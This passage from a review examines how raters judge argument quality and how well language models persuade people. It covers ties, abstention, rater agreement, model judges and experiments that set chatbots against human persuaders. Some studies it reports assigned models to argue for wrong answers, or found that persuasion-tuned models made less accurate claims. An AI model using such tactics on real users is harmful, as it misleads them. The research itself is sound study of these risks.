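The tie rate in one dataset is also a poor guide to the rate in another. In the Webis data that Ocampo and colleagues used, crowdworkers made 13,952 comparisons of arguments on debate topics. They chose argument A in 46% to 48% of cases, depending on whether the question was about logic, rhetoric or contribution to the discussion, and argument B in about 40%. The remaining cases, roughly 12% to 14%, were ties, which is less than half the share in Tang and colleagues' data.

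One possible reason is that two arguments about a contested question are seldom interchangeable, while two correct replies to a factual question often are. This would fit the lower draw rate on highly subjective prompts. But the gap could also be because the Webis workers were paid and had different instructions. Only one worker judged each pair, so this dataset can't show whether its ties are repeatable either.

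### People do not abstain at random

Abstention means giving no verdict, either by choosing an abstain option or by skipping the item. In *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked workers to categorize 3,000 texts from each of three collections and to enter 0 if they were unsure and wanted to abstain. Workers abstained on 3.4% of news articles, 7.9% of consumer complaints and 3.0% of film plots. The researchers discarded these abstentions when they trained classifiers on the labels.

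*Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan, 2026) ranked the complaints by how uncertain a statistical classifier was about them. The ten workers who had sorted the complaints gave a category for 97.2% of the least uncertain tenth but only 82.7% of the most uncertain tenth. Individual workers' response rates ranged from about 75% to 97%.

Dropping the abstentions therefore changes the mix of items and of people. Suppose readers check 100 easy answers and 100 hard ones. They give verdicts on 97 of the easy answers, 87 of them right, and on 83 of the hard ones, 50 of them right. Accuracy on these verdicts is 137/180, or 76.1%. If they had guessed on the other 20 and got half right, accuracy on the full set would have been 147/200, or 73.5%.

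The bias is small here because readers rarely abstain. If they had answered only 50 of the hard items and got 30 right, accuracy would be 80% among the verdicts they gave and 72% on the full set. A protocol that encourages people to attempt hard items could look worse than one that doesn't, for that reason alone.

Researchers can correct part of this by giving the answered hard items more weight, so that easy and hard items count equally again. In the first example, that lowers the estimate to 75.0%. Reweighting by difficulty can't remove the remaining error of 1.5 points, because the people who abstained had no idea of the answer and would have done worse than those who answered the same items. A similar problem may affect contested arguments. If people without a settled view abstain, a larger share of the remaining verdicts comes from people who had made up their minds before reading.

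A low abstention rate doesn't show that a task is easy. Totakura and colleagues' workers labelled 79% of the complaints correctly and only 57% of the film plots, yet they abstained least on the plots. They may not have realised how often their idea of a comedy or a drama differed from the official label.

### Forced choice or an unsure option

The case for an unsure option is that people asked for an opinion often give one even if they had none before. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers who collect preferences for RLHF are running a survey and should worry about the same problems as survey researchers. They draw on Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Later work has found that adding an "I don't know" option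 can greatly change the distribution of answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues found a person in a dataset of chatbot ratings who had rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which one person's ratings of the same exchange differed by at least 15 points, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. These shares describe only inconsistent ratings. The classification also relied heavily on the content of the exchange, so unstable ratings of greetings counted as non-attitudes almost by definition.

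Unstable answers can shift overall results rather than cancel out. In a second dataset, about harmful prompts, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. These results don't show which verdict was right. They also don't show whether an unsure option would have removed the unstable ratings, because the raters had only a scale.

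In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) showed 480 people images of digits and let them answer "Yes", "No" or "Unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. For an ordinary handwritten digit, 14.2% of people on average marked at least one possibility as unsure. For images that a model had generated to be ambiguous, 41.8% did. The researchers turned the answers into probabilities for training image classifiers, counting "Unsure" either as much as "Yes" or half as much. Neither weight consistently gave more accurate models.

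The case against an unsure option is that it gives people an easy way to avoid thinking. Survey researchers call this satisficing, which means settling for an acceptable answer that takes little effort. In 2002, Jon Krosnick and colleagues reported on nine experiments in household surveys. People chose "no opinion" more often late in the questionnaire, and those putting in little effort chose it more often than others. Leaving the option out did not make the recorded opinions less consistent over time, which suggests that some people who chose it had opinions to give.

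Pavlovic and colleagues reject this objection, but their experiment doesn't settle it. Everyone had the unsure option, so they couldn't compare effort with a group that lacked it, and they excluded anyone who failed one of three attention checks. Deciding whether a smudge is a 4 or a 9 also takes less work than weighing two arguments about immigration, so people are probably less tempted to skip it.

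Researchers can make ties and "unsure" answers less attractive to lazy raters without removing them. *PARIKSHA* required a spoken explanation of 20 to 35 seconds whichever answer people chose, so calling a tie saved no time. Wen and colleagues paid programmers in a way that also discouraged "unsure" replies, but it rewarded honest people for guessing.

Researchers can also let people say they are unsure and then ask which way they lean. If 15 of the 25 unsure readers in the approval example lean towards "correct", the researcher can report 45% firm approval and 60% approval including leaners. Where gold labels exist, the researcher can check whether the leaners are right more often than chance. If they are not, forcing them to choose would only have added noise.

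In pairwise comparisons, researchers can include pairs for which they already know whether the two items are equivalent or one is better. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) does this to test language models as judges. A tie is correct when two answers are equivalent, but counts as "resolution loss" when people agree that one is better. In one set of 100 pairs built to differ moderately, both human annotators preferred the same answer in 91. They also recorded whether the final answers matched, which answer had more complete support and which had more specific reasoning, so a researcher could see the reasons for a tie. The same method would work for human readers of arguments. Readers who prefer one of two paraphrases of the same argument are probably guessing or reacting to style. Readers who call a tie between a sound argument and one that contradicts itself either missed the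 contradiction or did not look for one.

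## How far raters agree, and whether models can stand in for them

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), two law graduates read the same 180 pairs of machine-written legal arguments and chose the one in each pair that was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs. The arguments addressed questions from 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed. Four language models argued both sides of every case, and the graduates compared every two models once for each side of each case.

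The graduates did only slightly better than chance, since random choices would have matched on about 90 pairs. Cohen's kappa was 0.116. Random choices would match on 100 or more pairs about 8% of the time, so the data are only weak evidence that the graduates shared any standard. But a more favorable explanation fits equally well. Suppose one argument in every pair really is better, and each graduate independently picks it two times in three. Both would pick it in 4/9 of pairs and both would miss it in 1/9, so they would match in 5/9, which is 100 of the 180 pairs.

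Both graduates also gave the most wins to the same writer, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (59 and 53 of its 90 comparisons). Its combined 112 wins in 180 verdicts are hard to attribute to chance, so the verdicts contain some information even though the graduates disagreed on 80 pairs. The shared favorite alone would be weaker evidence, because with four writers it would happen by luck one time in four.

### Agreement in other studies

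Researchers have asked crowd workers to pick the more convincing of two arguments for the same position since Habernal and Gurevych's 2016 dataset. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) used this method with machine-written arguments for a ban on single-use plastics. They drew 50 pairs from a pool written by one model, and 288 people each judged ten pairs, with no option to call a tie.

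Other studies have changed the question or the scale. Elaraby, Litman and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions*, had models pick the better of two arguments and explain why, then had crowd workers compare the explanations. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024), in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, paired each of 2,697 short texts, such as news excerpts and debate remarks, with a model's rewrite. Raters judged which version used more persuasive language, and whether it was marginally, moderately or heavily more persuasive. Tian, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ForeSci*, had raters score 1,200 answers about where AI research was heading on how willing a skeptical reviewer would be to adopt the answer's decision.

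| Material | Task | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal arguments | Pick one of two | Two law graduates | 55.6%, kappa 0.116 |
| Arguments for a plastics ban | Pick one of two | 288 crowd workers | 56.0%, alpha 0.118 |
| Explanations of a model's choice | More, less or equally persuasive | Three crowd workers per pair | alpha 0.56 |
| Texts and their rewrites | Pick one and say by how much | Three crowd workers with humanities degrees per pair | alpha 0.61 |
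| Research answers | Rate from 1 to 7 | Three raters with or studying for doctorates | correlation 0.82, weighted kappa 0.82 |

### Why the figures differ so much

How far raters agree clearly depends on the criterion. Elaraby and colleagues' workers also answered yes-or-no questions about the explanations. They agreed closely on whether an explanation gave reasons against the rejected argument (alpha 0.82), but much less on whether it added anything new (0.31). Part of this gap may come from how common each answer was. If two raters each say "not new" 90% of the time, they will agree on 82% of items by chance, so 88% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.33.

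Raters can also understand the same question differently. Suttle and Lillis had two research assistants count the separate arguments in 50 legal submissions, and their counts matched for only one submission. One assistant used a coarser idea of what counts as an argument and consistently found fewer. A clearer definition could fix that, but "more likely to persuade a judge" is harder to define. Pauli and colleagues avoided some of this difficulty by asking about style, since two readers can agree that a headline uses pushier language than its rewrite even if it persuades only one of them.

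Expertise alone doesn't seem to produce agreement, since the law graduates matched each other no more often than the crowd workers did. The comparison is a little unfair to the graduates, because appeal judges had already disagreed on their cases. Tian and colleagues' raters had more guidance as well as more education. They had a description of each of the seven points on the scale, from "unusable" to "exceptional adopt", and instructions to give no credit for length, polish or confidence alone. Nobody has tested the same raters without this guidance, so it isn't clear how much it helped.

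Some of these figures look further apart than they are because the studies used different scales. Pairs of Tian and colleagues' raters gave exactly the same score 59.0% of the time, little more than the 56% in the forced-choice studies, although an exact match is harder with seven points than with two. But 98.5% of their scores were within one point of each other, and the weighted kappa counts a one-point difference as a small disagreement. In a forced choice, two readers count as disagreeing completely even if one finds argument A only very slightly better and the other finds B only very slightly better.

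The variety of the items may matter even more. On a rating scale, the expected correlation between two equally reliable raters is

V / (V + E),

where V is the variance of the items' quality and E is the variance of each rater's scores around it. Suppose raters' scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 points around an answer's quality. If quality itself has a standard deviation of 0.85 points, the correlation is 0.82. If the same raters see only answers of similar quality, with a standard deviation of 0.15, the correlation falls to 0.12. (These numbers are invented to resemble the results above.) Tian and colleagues' answers covered 120 tasks and came from several models and methods, while the arguments about plastics all took the same side of one question and came from one model.

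The plastics study gives some evidence against this explanation. Bamberger and colleagues sorted their pairs of arguments by the gap between the scores that a model judge, GPT-5-mini, had given them. People agreed with one another 58.4% of the time when the gap was small and 58.3% when it was large. Either larger differences in quality don't help people agree, or the model's scores don't capture the differences that people see. The second seems more likely, because 94% of participants passed two checks in which the researchers had deliberately spoiled one argument.

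### How a usable average comes from raters who disagree

Agreement coefficients measure how far individual raters agree, but most studies report averages across raters. If 60% of people prefer argument A to argument B, two randomly chosen people will both pick A 36% of the time and both pick B 16% of the time, so they will agree 52% of the time, barely more than chance. But the probability that a majority picks A grows with the number of raters.

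| Share of people who prefer A | Two raters agree | Kappa | Majority of 7 picks A | Majority of 42 picks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50.5% | 0.01 | 61% | 74% |
| 60% | 52% | 0.04 | 71% | 90% |
| 67% | 56% | 0.11 | 83% | 99% |
| 75% | 62.5% | 0.25 | 93% | over 99% |

(The last column splits tied votes evenly. Without them, 42 raters give A an outright majority 88% of the time when 60% of people prefer it. Kappa assumes that the favored argument is equally likely to appear in either position.)

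This is how Robinson and colleagues could get a stable ranking of debaters from raters whose alpha was only 0.188. Gienapp and colleagues used the same principle to infer their quality scores from 41,859 noisy comparisons. By choosing which pairs to compare, they cut the cost by up to 93%.

Averaging ratings reduces random noise but not a bias that all the raters share. Suppose every rater overrates a polished answer by half a point on a seven-point scale, and individual ratings also vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point. The typical error of an average of n ratings is then √(0.25 + 1/n). This is 1.12 points for one rater, 0.63 for seven and 0.52 for 42, and it never falls below 0.5 however many raters are added.

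Tian and colleagues' results suggest that raters can agree closely and still miss the same error. Some of the answers they scored drew the wrong kind of conclusion from relevant evidence, such as mistaking a symptom of a problem for its cause. These answers matched later research much less well than other answers did, but their persuasiveness scores were not consistently lower. The scores came from a statistical model trained on human ratings, so the failure to penalize these errors could be partly due to the model.

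### Carelessness and real differences in taste

Low agreement can mean that raters are clicking without much thought, or that they have read carefully and value different things. Two panels could each prefer argument A to argument B by two to one. In the first, every member has a two-thirds chance of choosing A each time they see the pair. In the second, two thirds of the members always choose A and the rest always choose B. In both panels, two members picked at random agree 56% of the time.

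Showing people the same pair twice would distinguish the panels, because members of the first would repeat their choice 56% of the time and members of the second would always repeat it. Leaving time between the showings helps, because people may otherwise remember their first answer. Neither the law graduates nor the plastics raters judged a pair twice, so we can't tell how much of their disagreement comes from differences in taste. Some raters are certainly inconsistent, like the person in Ghafouri and colleagues' data whose scores for the same greeting varied widely.

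Attention checks identify the most careless raters. Bamberger and colleagues recruited 310 people and gave them two pairs in which one argument had been spoiled. The better argument was picked both times by 292 of them. Someone who clicks at random passes both checks a quarter of the time. If attentive people never fail, the 18 failures imply about 24 random clickers, of whom about six passed. Six random clickers among 292 people are too few to explain agreement as low as an alpha of 0.118. But the checks were easy, and someone who notices a spoiled argument may still skim two good ones.

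Pauli and colleagues used a stricter rule. They allowed each rater at most one mistake on the check questions and required a kappa above 0.2 between raters who had judged the same batch. Otherwise they had the batch judged again, replacing 15.9% of the annotations in total. The two law graduates would have failed this test. The rule removes careful raters who see things differently along with careless work, which raises the agreement that the researchers report. The alpha of 0.61 is therefore partly a result of the selection. They didn't publish the alpha for the original annotations, which would have shown how much the selection raised it.

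*Ranking Passages for Argument Convincingness* reports that filtering pairwise choices for transitivity effectively cleans crowd data. Choices are transitive if they contain no cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. This filter doesn't require raters to agree with a particular person, but it can discard honest choices, because careful readers can produce cycles too.

Researchers can also keep all the choices and model the raters. Habernal and Gurevych used an algorithm called MACE to turn several workers' choices into one label, as *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning* (2018) describes. MACE estimates each worker's reliability from how their answers fit with everyone else's, and gives reliable workers more weight. A simple version for the Bradley–Terry model is

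P(rater r picks i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_r(β_i − β_j))),

where β is the logarithm of an argument's strength and a_r is the rater's reliability. If i is twice as strong as j, a rater with a reliability of 1 picks it 67% of the time, one with 0.5 picks it 59% of the time, and one with 0 picks it half the time.

This model assumes that all raters would produce the same ranking if they were careful enough, so a thoughtful reader with unusual taste gets a low reliability score and little influence. Avoiding this requires another term for how much each rater values features such as statistics or personal stories. Estimating that term takes many judgments per person. Bamberger and colleagues collected only ten from each rater, which they acknowledge was too few for tests on individual raters.

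### Raters who ask a chatbot

Crowd workers can paste both arguments into a chatbot and submit its choice. Wen and colleagues dropped programmers whose replies looked like ChatGPT's, so some recruits do try this. That doesn't show how common it is among people who compare arguments, who may submit only a click and leave no text to inspect.

The usual quality checks do little to catch raters who use chatbots. A chatbot can recognize a spoiled argument and write the one or two sentences of explanation that Elaraby and colleagues required. Raters who use the same chatbot may even do better on checks based on agreement, because they will tend to give the same answers.

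Suppose 30% of raters use one chatbot that always gives the same verdict on a pair, while the others agree with one another 56% of the time and with the chatbot 57% of the time. Overall agreement is then

0.09 × 100% + 0.49 × 56% + 0.42 × 57% = 60%,

and kappa rises from 0.12 to about 0.21. The panel looks more reliable although fewer people have read the arguments. The chatbot's apparent agreement with people would also rise, from 57% to 70%, so a researcher might conclude that it can replace the raters it has already partly replaced. Having some people judge the same pairs under supervision would give a comparison group.

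### Model judges in place of people

Researchers use models as judges because they are cheap and fast, but they need human judgments to check whether the models are adequate substitutes. In the plastics study, GPT-5-mini agreed with the human majority on 36 of the 50 pairs, or 72%. Bamberger and colleagues compare this with the 56% agreement between individual people, but matching a majority is easier than matching one person. On average, 65% of raters were in the majority, so a typical person matched it 65% of the time. The model's seven-point lead over a typical person is smaller than the margin of error for 50 pairs, about 12 points.

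They also report an "advantage probability" of 84.1%. To calculate it, they removed one person at a time and counted how often the model agreed with the remaining raters at least as well as that person did. The model passes whenever it chooses the same argument as the person, and fails only when the person is in the majority and the model is not. A coin toss would therefore pass about 67% of the time, and another randomly chosen rater about 78%. The model did better than both, but it beat the random rater by only about 6 percentage points.

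Model judges can also rank writers in nearly the same order as people do without matching every verdict. In Elaraby and colleagues' study, GPT-4 ranked the explanations of seven models, including its own. It put 19 of the 21 pairs of models in the same order as people did. People had ranked GPT-4 second, and it ranked itself third, so it showed no obvious preference for its own writing.

In the legal study, however, the model judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive writer, while neither law graduate ranked it last. Suttle and Lillis suggest that the model judges respond to features that the graduates did not consider important. But the model judges had to decide the cases after reading both sides, whereas the graduates compared two arguments for the same side. The graduates also gave too few verdicts to establish the order of the lowest-ranked writers. GPT-4o won 84 of 180,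 and Gemini 3 Pro, which came last, won 73.

Training a model on human ratings can help it judge as people do. Tian and colleagues' statistical model identified the higher-rated of two answers to the same task 82% of the time, on tasks it had not seen in training. Its scores correlated at 0.73 with the raters' average, which is lower than the 0.82 between two individual raters, even though an average is easier to predict than one person's score. Habernal and Gurevych's models chose the more convincing argument with 76% to 78% accuracy, but the researchers had already removed ties, unreliable cases and cycles from the labels. A model would probably score lower on the full set, where people often disagreed.

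### Predicting a majority and predicting a person

The weakest result for model judges comes from Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*. They used 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite challenges and award a "delta" to replies that change their view. In each pair, one reply had earned a delta and the other had not. They showed eight models the original post and one reply at a time, and asked each to play the poster and say whether the reply had changed its view. The models' agreement with the posters' own verdicts, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.079 to 0.178.

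This looks far worse than 72%, but the two figures are on different scales. If GPT-5-mini sides with the majority on 72% of the plastics pairs, and an average of 65.2% of people belong to that majority, it will agree with one randomly chosen person about

0.72 × 0.652 + 0.28 × 0.348 = 57%

of the time. That corresponds to a kappa of about 0.13, in the middle of Chen and colleagues' range. Their models were right 54% to 59% of the time. A judge can therefore predict a crowd's preference fairly well and still be poor at predicting any one member of the crowd.

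The tasks also differ in ways that make the close match partly a coincidence. Whether a reply changes someone's mind depends on what they already know and care about, and the models saw only the post. The labels are imperfect too. If a poster found a reply convincing only after further discussion, Chen and colleagues counted the first reply as a failure. A delta also doesn't distinguish a small concession from a complete change of mind.

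Some of the models' errors came from a bias towards answering yes or no. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite classified 80% of replies as having changed its view, and GLM-4.7 classified 33% that way, while the true figure was half. In signal detection terms, the two models were almost equally good at telling persuasive replies from unpersuasive ones (a d' of about 0.3), but their biases ran in opposite directions. When Chen and colleagues asked Gemini to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, it predicted a change of view for only 20% of the same replies. A researcher who used Gemini to estimate how often these replies were persuasive could therefore get 20% or 80%, depending on the prompt.

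Asking the models again would not help much. When Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment, seven of the eight models gave the same verdict on at least 86% of replies, so most of their errors were stable. Adding more models may not help much either. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.19 to 0.55, higher than any model's agreement with the posters, which suggests that the models share some of their mistakes. For example, people were more likely to award a delta to replies that introduced new vocabulary, while the models were less likely to. A panel of such models would agree more than a panel of people but could still share a bias.

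Chen and colleagues did not ask other people to predict which replies had earned a delta. Human raters agree so little about arguments that a stranger who read the same post might do no better than the models. Without that comparison, the best model's kappa of 0.178 could mean that the model is bad at predicting what persuades people, or that a post contains too little information for anyone to predict its author's reaction.

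## Whether arguments rated persuasive change minds

Health campaigns, like studies of machine-written arguments, rely on ratings of persuasiveness. Before paying to run an anti-smoking advertisement, a campaign may show several drafts to smokers, ask how persuasive each one is, and run the one rated highest. Health researchers call this rating perceived message effectiveness. A message's actual effectiveness is how far it changes attitudes, intentions or behavior. Researchers disagree about whether the rating predicts which of two messages will change more minds.

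### Comparing people and comparing messages

*The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis of 40 results, found a correlation of 0.41 between people's ratings of a message and their attitudes, after correcting for measurement error. O'Keefe later tested more directly whether ratings predict effectiveness, by counting how often the message that people rated higher was also the more effective one. This happened only 58% of the time, which is not statistically different from chance, according to Jongenelis, Drane and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of the Alcohol Message Perceived Effectiveness Scale*.

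Both results can be right, because the correlation compares people and O'Keefe compared messages. Suppose three smokers see ad A and three similar smokers see ad B. Each rates the ad out of ten, then says how strongly they intend to quit. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Ratings | Intention to quit | Average rating | Average intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad A | 4, 6, 8 | 3, 5, 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Ad B | 3, 5, 7 | 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 6 |

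Across the six smokers, ratings and intentions to quit have a correlation of 0.83. Yet the campaign would choose ad A because it has the higher rating, even though ad B produces the stronger intention to quit.

People's ratings of ads can correlate with their intentions even if the ads have no effect. A smoker who has already set a date to quit will probably like an anti-smoking ad, and will probably also smoke less next month. *Effects of Vaping Prevention Messages on Electronic Vapor Product Beliefs, Perceived Harms* reports such a result from a trial that randomly assigned 569 young adults in Vermont to see eight messages about vaping or eight about sun safety. The vaping messages had no detectable effect on beliefs about vaping, perceived harms or behavior. But among the people who saw them, those who rated them more effective were less likely to say a month later that they intended to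 try cigarettes.

O'Keefe's 58% may understate how well ratings predict which of two messages is more persuasive, because studies of actual effects can also be wrong. When two messages work almost equally well, chance largely determines which one does better in a study. If the studies and the ratings each independently identified the better message 70% of the time, they would agree in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, of cases. Ratings would then be a fairly useful guide, but nobody knows whether the studies were that unreliable.

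Defenders of ratings have replied with studies that follow people over time. Jongenelis and colleagues showed 3,001 Australian drinkers one of three messages, such as advice to keep count of their drinks. Three weeks later, 1,749 of them reported how often they had followed the advice. Those who had rated their message higher followed it more often, even after the analysis accounted for how often they had done so before. This partly answers the objection about smokers who were going to quit anyway, but some drinkers may have been planning a change that their past behavior didn't show. The analysis also compares people again, not messages, so it doesn't test whether the highest-rated message was the most effective.

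The trial in Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024), *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*, does compare messages. It randomly assigned 1,514 American adolescents to watch vaping prevention ads or control videos over three weeks. The ads got higher ratings at the first visit, and the adolescents who watched them were less susceptible to vaping at the last visit. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, cite this as evidence against the critics. But the trial offers only one comparison, and vaping ads are easy to tell from control videos. It doesn't show that ratings can identify the more effective of two vaping ads, which is what a campaign needs to know.

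The wording of the rating seems to matter. In the Australian study, ratings of a message's effect on the reader ("motivates me to reduce the amount of alcohol I drink") predicted behavior better than ratings of whether it was believable or easy to understand. Ma and colleagues found a similar difference. Studies of machine-written arguments usually ask which argument is more convincing or persuasive, which is closer to a judgement of the text than to a report of its effect on the reader.

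### Paid persuaders in a quiz

Researchers can avoid ratings by checking what people do after someone tries to persuade them. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave 888 Americans a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question. Some questions were trivia, some paired the right answer with an invented one (Edvard Munch painted either *The Scream* or "The Ballet of the Swan"), and some asked what would happen in two weeks, such as whether New York would be warmer.

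Of these quiz takers, 180 worked alone. Another 354 chatted about each question with a human persuader, and 354 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders each earned a bonus of £10, twice the basic fee.

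One question was whether Darwin sailed on the Beagle. A human persuader arguing for the wrong answer claimed the ship was the Terrier, named after the boat builder's favorite breed of dog. Claude claimed it was the Endeavour and that the Beagle had been Captain Cook's ship.

| | Alone | Human persuader | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a persuader arguing for the right answer | – | 85.1% | 88.6% |
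| Followed a persuader arguing for the wrong answer | – | 35.4% | 45.7% |
| Accuracy when the persuader argued for the right answer | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when the persuader argued for the wrong answer | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |
| Average confidence | 66.5% | 75.3% | 78.9% |

(The first and third rows differ because nobody knew the right answers to the forecasting questions at the time. The researchers counted people as following a truthful persuader if they chose the answer that fitted the recent trend, and scored accuracy later from what happened.)

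The first two rows are hard to interpret without the solo group. A persuader who argued for the right answer and had no influence would still seem to persuade people about 70% of the time, because people answering alone were right that often. If persuaders had chosen their own side, a well-informed model would usually have argued for the right answer and been credited with correct answers that people would have given anyway.

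Assigning the persuader's side at random makes it possible to measure persuasive power separately from whether the persuader is right. Accuracy was 27.3 points higher when Claude argued for the right answer than when it argued for the wrong one. Half of that gap, 13.7 points, measures how far Claude pulled people towards its side. The same calculation gives 7.8 points for human persuaders, so Claude was more persuasive. When persuaders argued for each side half the time, average accuracy was about 69% with Claude and 70% with a human, about the same as when people answered alone.

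Claude raised people's accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong ones. Only 30% of the answers people gave on their own were wrong, so a truthful persuader had less room to make a difference. On balance, Claude corrected about 41% of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong and spoiled about 22% of those that would have been right. For human persuaders, the figures were 26% and 11%. Both were therefore more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, but they could still lead people to wrong ones.

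More worryingly, persuasion raised people's confidence much more than their overall accuracy, as consultancy did in the debate experiments. People working alone were slightly less confident than their accuracy justified, while those who talked to Claude were overconfident by about 10 points and those who talked to a person by about 5. In every group, more confident answers were still more likely to be right.

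Claude's advantage was about 13 points at the start of the quiz and fell by about one point per question, mainly because people became less willing to follow Claude to wrong answers. Once people had stayed at least 80% sure of a right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. Claude therefore lost some influence after arguing for a few obvious falsehoods, even though quiz takers didn't learn the right answers until the end.

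In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, people chose the wrong answer more often when the model argued for it than when human persuaders had (34.7% against 28.2%). They were not significantly more likely to choose the right answer when the model, rather than a human, argued for it. This comparison is weaker because the human results came from the earlier experiment.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

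The human persuaders in the quiz wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70, so better human persuaders might have matched Claude. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes four experiments in which the researchers looked for the strongest human persuaders they could find. The experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. Three of the experiments measured attitudes. People rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on three scales from 0 to 100, talked to a person or a model for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral subject.

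The human persuaders were ordinary online workers, the top tenth of 1,154 workers in a persuasion tournament, debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and professional fundraisers. The debaters voted on which proposals to argue for and did about eight hours of paid research. The best performers in the expert groups could win prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Attitude change against the control group | Advantage of AI |
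|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the human groups. No individual human persuader did better than the models' average once the researchers allowed for chance.

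During the coaching, debaters could talk to the model that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how much each of their own conversations had changed the other person's mind, and look up what the model would have written instead. Afterward they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their one-point improvement could easily be due to chance.

Limiting the models' speed and message length worked better. The models normally replied within a second and wrote 294 words per message, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' speed and length, the models' advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The test changed speed and length together, so it can't show which mattered more. The rules also slowed the human persuaders, who could not paste prepared text or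 type while waiting for a reply. Debaters with prepared answers might have done better.

The researchers attribute the models' advantage to the number of factual claims they make. Unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and restricted ones made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and machine persuaders, the groups that made more claims changed attitudes more (R² = 0.89). But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters averaged only about five per conversation and still changed attitudes as much as the restricted models did.

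Liu, Salvi and colleagues suggested a different reason for Claude's success in the quiz, its heavier use of words such as "absolutely" and "completely". In the contest with experts, the models won even though they used fewer such words than people did.

### Persuasion and the accuracy of claims

Policy proposals have no known correct answer, so the researchers used an automated system to extract factual claims from the conversations and check them against web searches. The total number of claims predicted attitude change better than the number of accurate claims did. People seemed to have little idea when a persuader was misleading them. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up.

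*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes an earlier, larger study by the same group, in which more than 42,000 people in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with 19 models. Their attitudes moved by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. Further training and instructions to pack in information made the models more persuasive but also tended to make their claims less accurate.

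In the quiz, the researchers knew which conclusion was right and could count the people who reached it. With policy arguments, checking the claims shows how honestly a persuader argued but not whether anyone ended up with a better view, because a persuader can support a sensible proposal with false statistics or a foolish one with true facts.

In the large study, tailoring arguments to people's attitudes and demographics made little difference to how far their views moved. Carrella and colleagues, by contrast, found in three experiments that people rated political ads matched to their personality as more persuasive than other ads. Personality and short ads may work differently from demographics and long conversations, but the choice of measure may also explain the different results. Carrella and colleagues asked people only for ratings, including whether they liked the ad and would click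 on its link, and did not measure whether anyone's political views had changed.

### From attitudes to signatures and donations

People can also change their minds without acting on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could persuade British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The study recorded 17,950 responses from 14,779 people. Signing required people to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organization. Persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with conversations about a neutral subject.

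The approaches that most changed people's attitudes differed from those that got the most signatures. In the second experiment, models told to give information about the issue were among the most successful at increasing support for the petition, but they were the least successful at getting people to sign it, raising signing by 16.2 points. Models that could combine seven approaches, such as emotional appeals and helping people plan when to act, raised signing by 23.7 points.

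Hackenburg and colleagues also compared persuasive approaches rather than people, as O'Keefe had called for. Across the 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment, those from which people said they had learned more also increased support for the petition more (a correlation of 0.87). Learning isn't the same as persuasiveness, but this suggests that people's reports about a conversation can predict which approach will change attitudes. The reports did not predict which approach would produce more signatures (a correlation of −0.15).

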